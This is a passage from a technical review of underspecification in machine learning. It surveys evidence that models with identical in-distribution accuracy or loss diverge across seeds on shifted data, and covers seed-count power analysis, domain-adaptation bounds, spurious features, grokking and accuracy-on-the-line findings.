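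D'Amour and colleagues counted a spread in stress-test scores as evidence only after further checks. They compared its size with the spread in IID scores or with the gaps between different kinds of model. Where they had enough models, they also measured whether the IID ranking predicted the stress-test ranking. If it did, the models had not really been tied. Finally, they looked for signs that the models differed systematically, since a small test set can produce a spread by chance.

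They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common baseline, to name the objects in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images, for the same task. The stress tests used artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives mean accuracy and the standard deviation across copies.

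| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (IID) | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

Pixelation lowers the average ResNet-50's accuracy by 56 points and makes the standard deviation across seeds more than 20 times as large as on clean images. The seed therefore matters much more than the IID scores suggest, but it explains little of the total loss, because no seed comes close to avoiding the drop. On HANS swaps, by contrast, the best and worst seeds differ by 66 points.

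The spread on ObjectNet is small, so D'Amour and colleagues tested whether it could be noise. They calculated how much accuracy would vary if the errors fell at random among the copies. On ObjectNet, the actual variation was larger than this (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50, and lower still for BiT), but on ImageNet it was not. Two ResNet-50s also gave different answers on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 16% of ImageNet images. Among the BiT copies, ImageNet accuracy still partly predicted ObjectNet accuracy (rank correlation 0.47).

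### Medical images, language and health records

There is less evidence from medical imaging. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera absent from training. Performance varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set, and a test that accounted for the new camera's small sample (287 images) gave p = 0.007. Two copies had about equally reliable predicted probabilities on the familiar cameras, but their reliability differed clearly on the new one.

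Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier that differed only in random seed varied more on some skin types than overall. The variation looked larger than chance for only one of the four skin types tested (p = 0.03). One such result in four tests is weak evidence, and D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

For language, D'Amour and colleagues varied the pretraining seed as well as the fine-tuning seed. They pretrained a large version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each of the five 20 times, giving 100 models per task. On one task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, all 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then measured how closely each model's preference for "he" or "she" with a given profession followed the share of women in that profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across seeds, nearly the same range that earlier work had found across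 different types of model (0.31 to 0.55).

They also repeated the natural language inference experiment. MNLI accuracy stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, and its rank correlation with HANS accuracy was only 0.07. Models with the same pretraining seed performed more similarly on HANS than models with different ones, which is consistent with McCoy et al.'s guess that repeating the pretraining would add to the variation. MNLI accuracy was a better predictor of accuracy on sentences with spelling errors (correlations of 0.40 and 0.43), so how well IID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy depends on the kind of shift.

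The last system predicted acute kidney injury from the hospital records of 703,782 patients. Doctors diagnose the condition from a blood test, which they order routinely in the morning and at other times when a patient worries them. A model can therefore use the timing of tests to make its predictions, although timing reflects hospital routine more than kidney function. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models, using five seeds for each of three recurrent architectures. They then shifted the recorded times and removed tests unrelated to the diagnosis.

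The models' scores fell and spread out. Part of that spread could come from the three designs, but the researchers also compared two models that differed only in seed. One changed its risk estimates far more than the other, and the two models' flipped decisions were mostly for different patients or times. A hospital that retrained the same system could get a model with the same test score but different weaknesses.

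### Smaller tasks and wider spreads

The widest spreads come from artificial tasks, where a single correct rule solves every test. In *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018) trained 50 recurrent networks to replace each input symbol with three symbols from a matching set. The training inputs had five to ten symbols, with no repeats. All 50 networks scored between 99.73% and 99.88% on similar inputs. Their scores ranged from 0.15% to 97.6% on inputs of 11 to 15 symbols, and from 46% to 99.85% on inputs with repeated symbols.

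No seed was best on every test. The network that scored 97.6% on long inputs had the lowest score on repeated symbols, and the two scores had a correlation of −0.71 across the 50 networks. Choosing a seed by its score on one kind of shifted data would have tended to give a poor score on the other.

Successful generalization can also be rare. Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, trained recurrent networks to apply lookup tables one after another, and tested them on inputs withheld from each combination. About 2% of the networks exceeded 80% accuracy, and 0.75% exceeded 90%. They report training 50,000 networks, but McCoy et al. give the number as 5,000.

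Transformers show the same sensitivity on inputs longer than those seen in training. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained a small Transformer to add numbers of up to 40 digits. With a suitable position encoding and number format, the best of ten runs could add 100-digit numbers with over 98% accuracy. All ten runs were perfect on numbers of the lengths seen in training, but their accuracy on longer numbers varied widely. Accuracy on long sums also fluctuated between checkpoints of the same run.

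*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) trained models on a main task and, at longer input lengths, on a related task. With identical data, some seeds produced models that generalized to the longer lengths on the main task and others did not, while accuracy at the trained lengths remained stable.

With only a few seeds, it is hard to see how the results are distributed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained hundreds of copies of a network at each model size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of networks that generalized and one of networks that mostly failed, so hardly any networks scored near the mean. The share of networks that generalized rose gradually with model size, but a researcher who trained only one network per size could see a sudden jump at a size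 that depended on the seed.

### Which random choice matters

*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) separates the effects of starting weights and data order by running every combination of several of each. The two contributed about equally to the variation in BERT's validation scores. Zhou and colleagues ran a similar grid for addition, with three sets of starting weights and five data orders. Order made a large difference for some starting weights and little for others. Liška and colleagues found that starting weights did not determine which of their networks succeeded, and suggested that the order of tasks and weight updates was responsible.

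*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, November 2026) suggests that the two can't be judged separately. Yang and Park pretrained 278 copies of a small Transformer on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each copy to calculate angles between lines joining cities. In each training example, the cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world, while the generalization test used examples that mixed the two regions.

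The final pretraining losses of all 278 copies were within a 5% band. After fine-tuning, the median accuracy on new examples of the trained kind was 89%, but accuracy on mixed regions ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 copies reached 30%. The 27 copies with the lowest pretraining loss included just two of those 15, so choosing by pretraining loss would have missed most of them. When Yang and Park recombined the starting weights and data orders of ten runs, neither a run's weights nor its data order reliably reproduced its score.

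They traced the differences to how each copy represented the cities internally. Training a poor copy to match a good copy's internal representation raised its accuracy on mixed regions to about 28%. Training the poor copy to match the good copy's outputs left its accuracy at 7%. Two models can therefore behave almost identically on the pretraining data and still differ in what they can learn next.

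### Does a lucky seed stay lucky?

A developer could train many copies of a model with different seeds and keep the best, but this works only if the best copy's advantage carries over to new data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) examines this for certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a program can prove that no change below a set size alters the model's answer. Le and Cao trained ten image classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ten to detect frost in photographs of Mars.

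The MNIST models' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, partly because Le and Cao stopped training once test accuracy reached 99.4%. At one perturbation size, the models' certified robustness averaged 54%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On the Mars images, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points. Le and Cao list 11 papers that report improvements in certified robustness of up to 9.85 points without giving confidence intervals.

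The 100 inputs checked for each model were split into two halves, and the models' scores on the two halves were compared. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.97 at every size of change, so seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other. On Mars the correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.83.

The difference may reflect the size of the test more than anything about Mars. With 50 inputs in each half, chance can shift a score by about seven points. That has little effect on a ranking when the models differ by 29 points, but it can reorder them when they differ by six, as they did on Mars at the lowest correlation. Ten models are also too few to measure a weak correlation well, and the 95% interval around 0.31 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. Both halves came from the same source, so even the MNIST result doesn't show that a seed that scores well would still do so after a shift in the data.

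### Larger models

Seed studies can show that a training recipe (the data, architecture and training method) does not determine a behaviour. One well-measured spread is enough, such as when the same recipe produces one model that scores 0% on subject-object swaps and another that scores 66%. A result from a single run may therefore not hold for the architecture in general.

We can't tell from these studies how common large spreads are in current large models. Most used models that are tiny by today's standards, and the researchers chose tests on which they expected problems. Pretraining a leading model dozens of times to find out would be far too expensive.

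The evidence on model size is mixed. Zhao and colleagues imitated repeated training by resetting the last layers of two Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and retraining each 80 times. They tested the copies on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. With the same mix of training data, the smaller model's copies split into a group near 0% and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing, while the larger model's copies all scored around 25% or higher. But the larger model's copies split in the same way when the mix contained fewer multiple-choice examples, so size may only change the data mix at which seeds matter.

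Yang and Park tested Pythia, a family of language models with ten public pretraining runs at each of several sizes. They taught the models separate facts about invented people and places, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across seeds at 160 million parameters and from 30% to 54% at 410 million, so here the larger model varied more. Yang and Park say nobody knows whether the effect persists at larger scale.

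The seed still matters in language model fine-tuning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), reruns that changed only the seed varied about twice as much as the usual error bar, which accounts only for the choice of test questions.

### How many seeds a fair comparison needs

Suppose a researcher trains two recipes with $n$ seeds each, and scores vary across seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs roughly

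$$n \approx 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

seeds per recipe. For subject-object swaps, $\sigma$ is 17 points. A 20-point difference then takes about 12 seeds per recipe, a 10-point difference about 46, and a 5-point difference about 185. With ResNet-50 on pixelated images, where $\sigma$ is 2.4, a 2-point difference takes about 23. On clean ImageNet images $\sigma$ is only 0.11, so in principle a single run of each recipe would reveal a half-point difference. A number of seeds that is ample for an IID comparison can therefore be far too small for a generalization split.

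Many papers report three or five seeds. With five per recipe, a difference on the swaps would have to exceed about 25 points to be statistically significant. Three seeds are worse than the formula implies, because they also give a poor estimate of $\sigma$. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compared two versions of a system on ImageNet-R, another set of shifted test images. They differed by only 0.03 points on average over three seeds, but the 95% interval ran from −1.8 to 1.7, so either version could be more than a point better. Adding test images would help little when most of the uncertainty comes from the training runs.

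The formula assumes that scores cluster around their mean. When runs either succeed or fail, as in the addition experiments, it is better to compare success rates. Telling a 50% success rate from a 30% one takes about 90 seeds per recipe. If only 5.4% of runs generalize well, as in Yang and Park's experiment, there is about a 75% chance that none of five seeds will, and a researcher needs about 54 seeds to have a 95% chance of seeing one that does.

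Zhou and colleagues reported only the best run for their main result, which is a form of oracle selection. Comparing recipes by their best runs is fair only if each recipe gets the same number of runs. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 17 points, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations, or 26 points, above the mean by luck alone.

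## Why can IID accuracy not tell these models apart?

An IID score measures a model only on inputs drawn from the training distribution $P$. Two models that agree on all of those inputs get the same IID score, even if they disagree on every other input.

The question-forming task in *Sometimes I am a Tree* is an extreme case. A model can solve it with a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb (such as "does" or "doesn't") to the front, or with a hierarchical rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" But the linear rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while the hierarchical rule turns it into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

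The training questions and the IID test set contain only sentences on which the linear and hierarchical rules give the same answer. Both rules score 100% on the IID test, and adding more such sentences would not separate them. The OOD test set contains only sentences on which the rules give different answers, and there the linear rule scores 0% and the hierarchical rule scores 100%.

### A guarantee for shifted data

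Learning theory does offer a guarantee about shifted data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider tasks with two possible labels and a class $\mathcal{H}$ of models, such as all the settings of one network's weights. They proved that every model $h$ in the class satisfies

$$R_Q(h) \le R_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) + \lambda$$

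where $R_P(h)$ is the model's error rate on the training distribution and $R_Q(h)$ its error rate on the shifted one.

The middle term measures how far apart the distributions are, as far as models in this class are concerned:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left| \Pr_{P}[h(x) \ne h'(x)] - \Pr_{Q}[h(x) \ne h'(x)] \right|$$

Half the divergence is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree on inputs from $P$ and how often they disagree on inputs from $Q$. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest value of $R_P + R_Q$ that any single model in the class achieves. If $\lambda$ is large, no model in the class does well on both distributions, and we can't expect training on $P$ alone to produce a good model for $Q$. When developers estimate the divergence from samples, the bound has one more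 term, which shrinks as the samples grow.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the model that achieves $\lambda$. On $Q$, the error of $h$ is at most the error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two models disagree. That rate is at most their disagreement rate on $P$ plus half the divergence. The models can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on $P$ is at most $R_P(h) + R_P(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

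Only the first term depends on which model the developer picked, so two models with the same IID error have the same bound, no matter how differently they behave on $Q$.

The bound also stops limiting the error under a large shift. If the class contains two models that always agree on $P$ and always disagree on $Q$, like the two question rules, half the divergence is 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100%. The same happens if the class contains both a model that perfectly separates training inputs from shifted ones and a model that always gives the same answer. A network can easily tell short commands from long ones, so the bound is about as loose as it can be under a length split.

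Estimating $\lambda$ also requires labels from $Q$. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 bounds of this kind and found that none of the original papers had calculated the whole bound. They then calculated four bounds for networks that classified digits and X-ray images. In their basic form, all four allowed error rates above 100%. Some became informative when they used part of the training data to tighten them, but this relied on the assumption that every input that can occur under $Q$ can also occur under $P$. Many generalization splits are designed to violate that assumption.

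*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) calls bounding a model's error under distribution shift without assumptions "fundamentally impossible". Its method looks for a "critic", a simple function that agrees with the model on the training distribution but disagrees with it on shifted inputs. If one exists, the model's error on those inputs could be high. The result depends on the model, so it could differ between two models that tie in distribution. The method needs unlabelled shifted inputs and assumes that the true labels follow a rule about as simple as the critics.

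### What a perfect score rules out

Many of the tied models in this report made no IID errors. If a model's true error rate is $p$, the chance that it answers $n$ independent test examples without a mistake is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. After a perfect score, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below $3/n$. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never occur in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* states the rule for samples of more than 30 people and warns that seeing no cases of a side effect doesn't show that the treatment can't cause it.

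A network with no errors on the 4,182 test commands of SCAN's simple split probably has an IID error rate below 0.07%. The same limit applies to every other network with a perfect score, so the score can't rank them. If two networks have true IID error rates of 0.01% and 0.05%, both will make no errors on a test set of 1,000 examples more than half the time.

A larger test set could separate those two networks, but it would rank them only by their error on $P$. The rule assumes that the test examples are drawn independently from one distribution, so $3/n$ bounds the error rate on that distribution only. Similarly, a drug trial in adults can't bound the rate of side effects in children.

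A model can have high IID accuracy and still fail on inputs that $P$ does produce, if they are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 IID inputs is of a certain kind, and the shifted data consists entirely of that kind. A model that gets every such input wrong can still score 99.99% on IID data, but it will score 0% after the shift. A developer would need about 30,000 IID test examples to have a 95% chance of seeing even one of these inputs.

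### Two features

Models can also have the same IID accuracy when it is well below 100%. Suppose a model must predict one of two equally common labels from two features. The robust feature matches the label 95% of the time everywhere. The spurious feature matches it 95% of the time in training but only 10% of the time after a shift. For simplicity, assume the two features' errors are independent.

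| Model | IID accuracy | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the robust feature | 95% | 95% |
| Uses only the spurious feature | 95% | 10% |
| Uses only the spurious feature, which matches 97% of training labels | 97% | 10% |

The first two models tie, and no combination of the features can beat them on IID data. The features disagree on 9.5% of training examples, and each is right in half of those cases, so a model gets the same IID score whichever one it follows. After the shift, the features disagree on 86% of examples, and the robust feature is right in nearly all of them.

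With these numbers, the bound of Ben-David and colleagues gives both models the same upper limit on shifted error. For a class that contains just these two models, half the divergence is 86% − 9.5% = 76.5%. The robust model has the smallest combined error, so $\lambda$ is 5% + 5% = 10%. Adding the 5% IID error that both models share gives a limit of 91.5%. This is close to the spurious model's actual shifted error of 90% but far above the robust model's 5%.

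Suppose that the spurious feature matches the label 97% of the time in training, as in the last row of the table. When the features disagree, the spurious one is now right more often, so the model with the highest possible IID accuracy always follows it and scores 97%. A developer who selects by IID accuracy will choose this model, which scores 10% after the shift, and a larger IID test set will make that choice more certain.

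### Underspecification and misspecification

The tie at 95% is a case of underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many models with similar error on the training distribution. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of models that the pipeline could return, the near-optimal ones can be written as

$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : R_P(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(g) + \varepsilon \}$$

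for some small tolerance $\varepsilon$. This causes trouble when the models in $\mathcal{F}^*$ behave differently on other distributions. A good model may be among them, but a procedure that responds only to IID error has no means of singling it out.

When the spurious feature matches 97% of the training labels, the task is misspecified. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) uses this term for cases where the model with the lowest IID error ($R_P$) isn't the one with the lowest OOD error ($R_Q$).

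D'Amour and colleagues call the same conflict a structural failure. They mention a network that classified skin lesions from photographs and relied heavily on ink marks, which doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs didn't show, so the best possible IID model would use the marks. In practice, the network would help make the diagnosis before doctors had drawn any marks.

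In the underspecified case, the robust model matches the others in IID accuracy, so a developer needs only some extra information to identify it. In the misspecified case, choosing the robust model means giving up two points of IID accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues think many perception tasks are underspecified, because the relevant parts of an image often determine the label almost completely.

More training data of the same kind doesn't resolve the conflict. In *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022) study "correlation shift", in which only the association between the label and the spurious attributes changes. They prove that a model can have the lowest possible error on the training distribution, and be almost perfect there, yet fail under such a shift. Since this model is already the best for $P$, more examples from $P$ would only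 bring training closer to it. They also prove that a model's expected loss is the same under every such shift if its output is independent of the spurious attributes given the label. The robust model in the two-feature example meets this condition.

### The conflict in linear regression

Teney and colleagues show that even linear regression can be misspecified. In their set-up, the target $y$ depends on invariant features $x_{\text{inv}}$ in the same way everywhere, while each spurious feature is a noisy copy of the target:

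$$y = \gamma^\top x_{\text{inv}} + \epsilon_{\text{inv}}, \qquad x_{\text{spu}} = y + \alpha^{e}\,\epsilon_{\text{spu}}$$

The superscript $e$ denotes the environment, ID or OOD, and the amount of noise in the spurious feature differs between the two. The developer fits the regression weights $\beta^{\text{ID}}$ by minimizing the squared error on ID data, then applies the same weights to OOD data.

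Adding a spurious feature lowers the ID loss. The regression could always give the new feature a weight of zero and keep its old loss, and a noisy copy of the target contains some information that the other features lack. The OOD loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OOD}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}^{\text{OOD}}\big[(y - x^\top\beta^{\text{OOD}})^2\big]}_{\text{loss with the best OOD weights}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}^{\text{OOD}}\big[(y - x^\top\beta^{\text{ID}})^2 - (y - x^\top\beta^{\text{OOD}})^2\big]}_{\text{extra loss from using the ID weights}}$$

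The new feature lowers the first part too, but it adds a positive term that contains the factor $\big((\alpha^{\text{ID}})^2 - (\alpha^{\text{OOD}})^2\big)^2$, the squared change in the feature's noise variance. If this term is large enough, the OOD loss rises while the ID loss falls.

Suppose a model has one invariant feature and one spurious feature. Let $y = x_{\text{inv}} + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ has variance 1, and let the spurious feature's noise have variance $\alpha^2$, which is 0.25 on ID data and 4 on OOD data. A model that gives weight $w$ to the spurious feature and $1-w$ to the invariant one has an expected squared error of $(1-w)^2 + w^2\alpha^2$.

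| Weight on the spurious feature | ID loss | OOD loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 2.60 |

Regression on ID data gives the spurious feature a weight of 0.8, which results in an OOD loss of 2.6, compared with 1 if the feature is left out. After the shift, the feature is noisier but its correlation with the target keeps the same sign, so ID and OOD performance can conflict without the correlation reversing. Both losses fall as the weight rises from 0 to 0.2, but between 0.2 and 0.8 the OOD loss rises while the ID loss keeps falling. Teney and colleagues also found real data in which ID and OOD performance improve together at first and then conflict.

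### Training continues after the score levels off

IID accuracy can also stop changing while the model keeps changing. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on small datasets generated by simple algorithms. Some networks fitted the training examples long before their held-out accuracy rose from chance to perfect, and smaller datasets needed more training. Power and colleagues named this delayed improvement "grokking".

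The held-out examples in that work resembled the training data, so in ordinary grokking, IID accuracy improves later than training accuracy. A developer who keeps checking an IID validation set will eventually see this improvement. The same validation set does not reveal the late OOD improvement that Murty and colleagues call "structural grokking". They found it on questions and verb tenses, and on strings of nested brackets, where the test strings had patterns of opening and closing that never occurred in training.

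Several explanations of grokking involve a slow drift towards simpler solutions once the training error is near zero. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) plotted loss against the overall size of a network's weights. The training loss was typically L-shaped, staying low once the weights were large enough, while the test loss was U-shaped and low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit the training data quickly and reach the middle range much later. Using this account, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from the algorithmic tasks.

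Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that doesn't use a neural network. They could induce it by adding input dimensions with spurious information. They suggest it may be possible in any method that uses both error and complexity to guide its search for a solution.

However, weight size alone doesn't explain structural grokking. Murty and colleagues found that weights grew during training in networks of every depth, including those that never generalized. A better predictor of generalization was how closely a tree-shaped computation could approximate what the network did with a sentence.

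Longer training doesn't always lead to the right rule either. *Sometimes I am a Tree* followed 50 seeds for 300,000 steps on several mixtures of training data. Training loss and IID accuracy were stable in every run, but in some runs OOD accuracy kept swinging, so two checkpoints from the same run can have identical IID scores and very different OOD scores. The question-forming runs that did settle ended at either 0% or 100% OOD accuracy.

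### Equal loss, different abilities

Developers of language models usually monitor pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts missing or upcoming words. Loss is a finer measure than accuracy, but models can tie on it too. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated artificial text from known rules so they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They trained models almost to that limit, then tested whether a simple classifier could recover facts about a sentence's hidden structure from a model's internal representations.

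| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The adversarial training added an objective meant to harm performance on later tasks without changing the pretraining loss. The lookup table is a hypothetical model whose internal representations are just the correct word probabilities. It has the lowest possible loss but the worst results. Training for longer after the loss had converged and using a larger model are more ordinary changes, and both improved results at nearly the same loss.

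Liu, Xie and colleagues attribute these differences to implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others with the same loss. Even a perfect model can't predict every word, so each batch of text still nudges the weights after the loss has reached its minimum. The researchers proved that, for a standard training algorithm and under certain assumptions, these nudges gradually move the weights towards flatter solutions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. On a measure of curvature where lower means flatter, the ordinarily trained model scored 8.0 and the adversarially trained one 19.3. Most of these tests used text from the same source as the pretraining data, so models with equal loss can differ even without a distribution shift.

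*Nexus* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) found the same effect in models of 130 million to 3 billion parameters trained on mixtures of real data. The study changed the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights. This left the 3-billion-parameter model's pretraining loss nearly the same but raised its accuracy by 15% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 8% on the harder MATH500. Its loss on OOD text fell by only 0.012.

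Their explanation starts from an expansion of the loss on a new task $T$:

$$\mathcal{L}_T(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_T(\theta_T^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta_T^* \rVert^2 \cdot c$$

Here $\theta$ is the pretrained model's weights, $\theta_T^*$ the nearest weights that are optimal for the new task, and $c$ the curvature of the loss between them. A pretrained model does better on the new task if the curvature is low, which is the benefit of flatness, or if its weights are close to the new optimum. Chen and colleagues aim for closeness, using an optimizer that favours weights at which different sources of training data, such as code and mathematics, produce similar updates.

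A proof for a simplified case with $K$ data sources and quadratic losses shows that the expected loss on a new task exceeds the training loss by $a\sigma^2/K$, where $a$ is the curvature and $\sigma^2$ measures how far apart the optimal weights for different tasks are. Two models with equal training loss can differ in $\sigma^2$, and therefore in expected loss on a new task. The proof assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution of tasks as the training sources, so it gives no guarantee for a task unlike all of them.

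### What decides between tied solutions

Gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights, tends to find solutions that are simple for that network. This simplicity bias helps when the intended rule is simpler than the shortcut, and hurts when the shortcut is simpler. For example, a network that can classify photographs of cows and camels by either shape or background may learn the background, because grass and sand are easier to tell apart than the animals.

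Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, show that models rely on spurious features even when simplicity bias does not explain it. They studied linear classifiers on tasks where the robust feature always predicts the label correctly and an equally simple spurious feature usually does. They traced this reliance to two kinds of imbalance in the training data.

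One is statistical and affects training that runs for a limited time. Suppose the label $y$ is 1 for cows and −1 for camels, the shape feature equals $y$, and the background feature equals $2y$ in 95% of photographs and $-2y$ in the rest. With logistic loss and weights that start at zero, the first update sets the weights for shape and background in the ratio 1 to 1.8. Because the background values are also twice as large, the background contributes 3.6 times as much as the shape to each decision and determines every prediction. Later updates correct the mistakes on the other 5% of photographs, but the reliance on the background fades very slowly.

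The other imbalance is geometric and can persist however long training runs. Fitting varied real shapes takes large weights. A classifier can use smaller weights if the background helps it classify typical photographs and it relies fully on shape only for unusual ones. Gradient descent on these tasks ends at the solution that separates the classes with the smallest weights, so the classifier keeps using the background. In an experiment with handwritten digits and an added "colour" feature, such a classifier's OOD accuracy fell steadily as colour and label became more strongly correlated in training. Nagarajan and colleagues also proved that, on these easy tasks, linear classifiers don't rely on the spurious feature when neither imbalance is present.

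Architecture matters because it changes which solutions are simple. For example, relative positions let the networks of Csordás and colleagues apply one rule at every place in a long SCAN output. Depth also has an effect. Murty and colleagues trained networks of two to ten layers, with ten seeds at each depth. Most seeds at intermediate depths eventually passed 80% on the OOD test, but few or none did in the shallowest and deepest networks.

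The training data can also affect which rule a model learns, even when no training example separates the rules. The question-forming models in *Sometimes I am a Tree* were also trained to copy statements unchanged. None of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule for questions when the copied statements had no clause between the subject and its verb, such as "who doesn't sing" in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Most seeds learned it when every copied statement had such a clause. These clauses vary in length, so a model can't link a verb to its subject from nearby words alone, and the tree structure becomes the more efficient solution. All of the models scored 100% on the IID test.

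## When does IID accuracy predict accuracy on shifted data?

IID accuracy often predicts OOD accuracy very well, though it can't guarantee anything about shifted data. The evidence comes mostly from image classification, where researchers have scored thousands of models on both original and shifted test sets. On many of these datasets, the model with the best IID accuracy also had the best accuracy on the shifted data, or close to it.

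### The case for IID accuracy

By 2019, researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same public test sets for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked whether the scores still held on fresh images. They built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, a straight line predicts the new accuracy from the old one:

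$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} \approx 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{original}} - 20.2\%$$

On CIFAR-10 the slope is 1.69. A slope above 1 is evidence against developers having overfitted the old test sets. Newer models come from more rounds of tuning, so overfitting should have made their gains smaller on the new images than on the old ones, but they were larger. Recht and colleagues suggest that the new images were slightly harder.

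Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Four of the test sets contained unmodified images from other sources. Lines fitted to the 78 ordinary models had $r^2$ values of 1.00 on the re-collected ImageNet test set, 0.95 on ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 on two sets of video frames. ($r^2$ is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.)

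A tight line also gives a stricter test of methods that are supposed to make models robust. Taori and colleagues define a model's effective robustness as its distance above the line:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f))$$

where $\beta$ is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for an ordinary model with the same IID accuracy. Their collection included 86 models trained with some explicit robustness technique, and on these four test sets most of them had almost no effective robustness. Among the more accurate models, the main exceptions had trained on far more data, and the best of those was only 2.1 points above the line. One network trained on 300 million images was slightly below it.

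In the widest survey, *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models. The table shows some of their results.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Re-collected images (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes, photographs from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
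| ImageNet | Re-collected images | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered household objects | New lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

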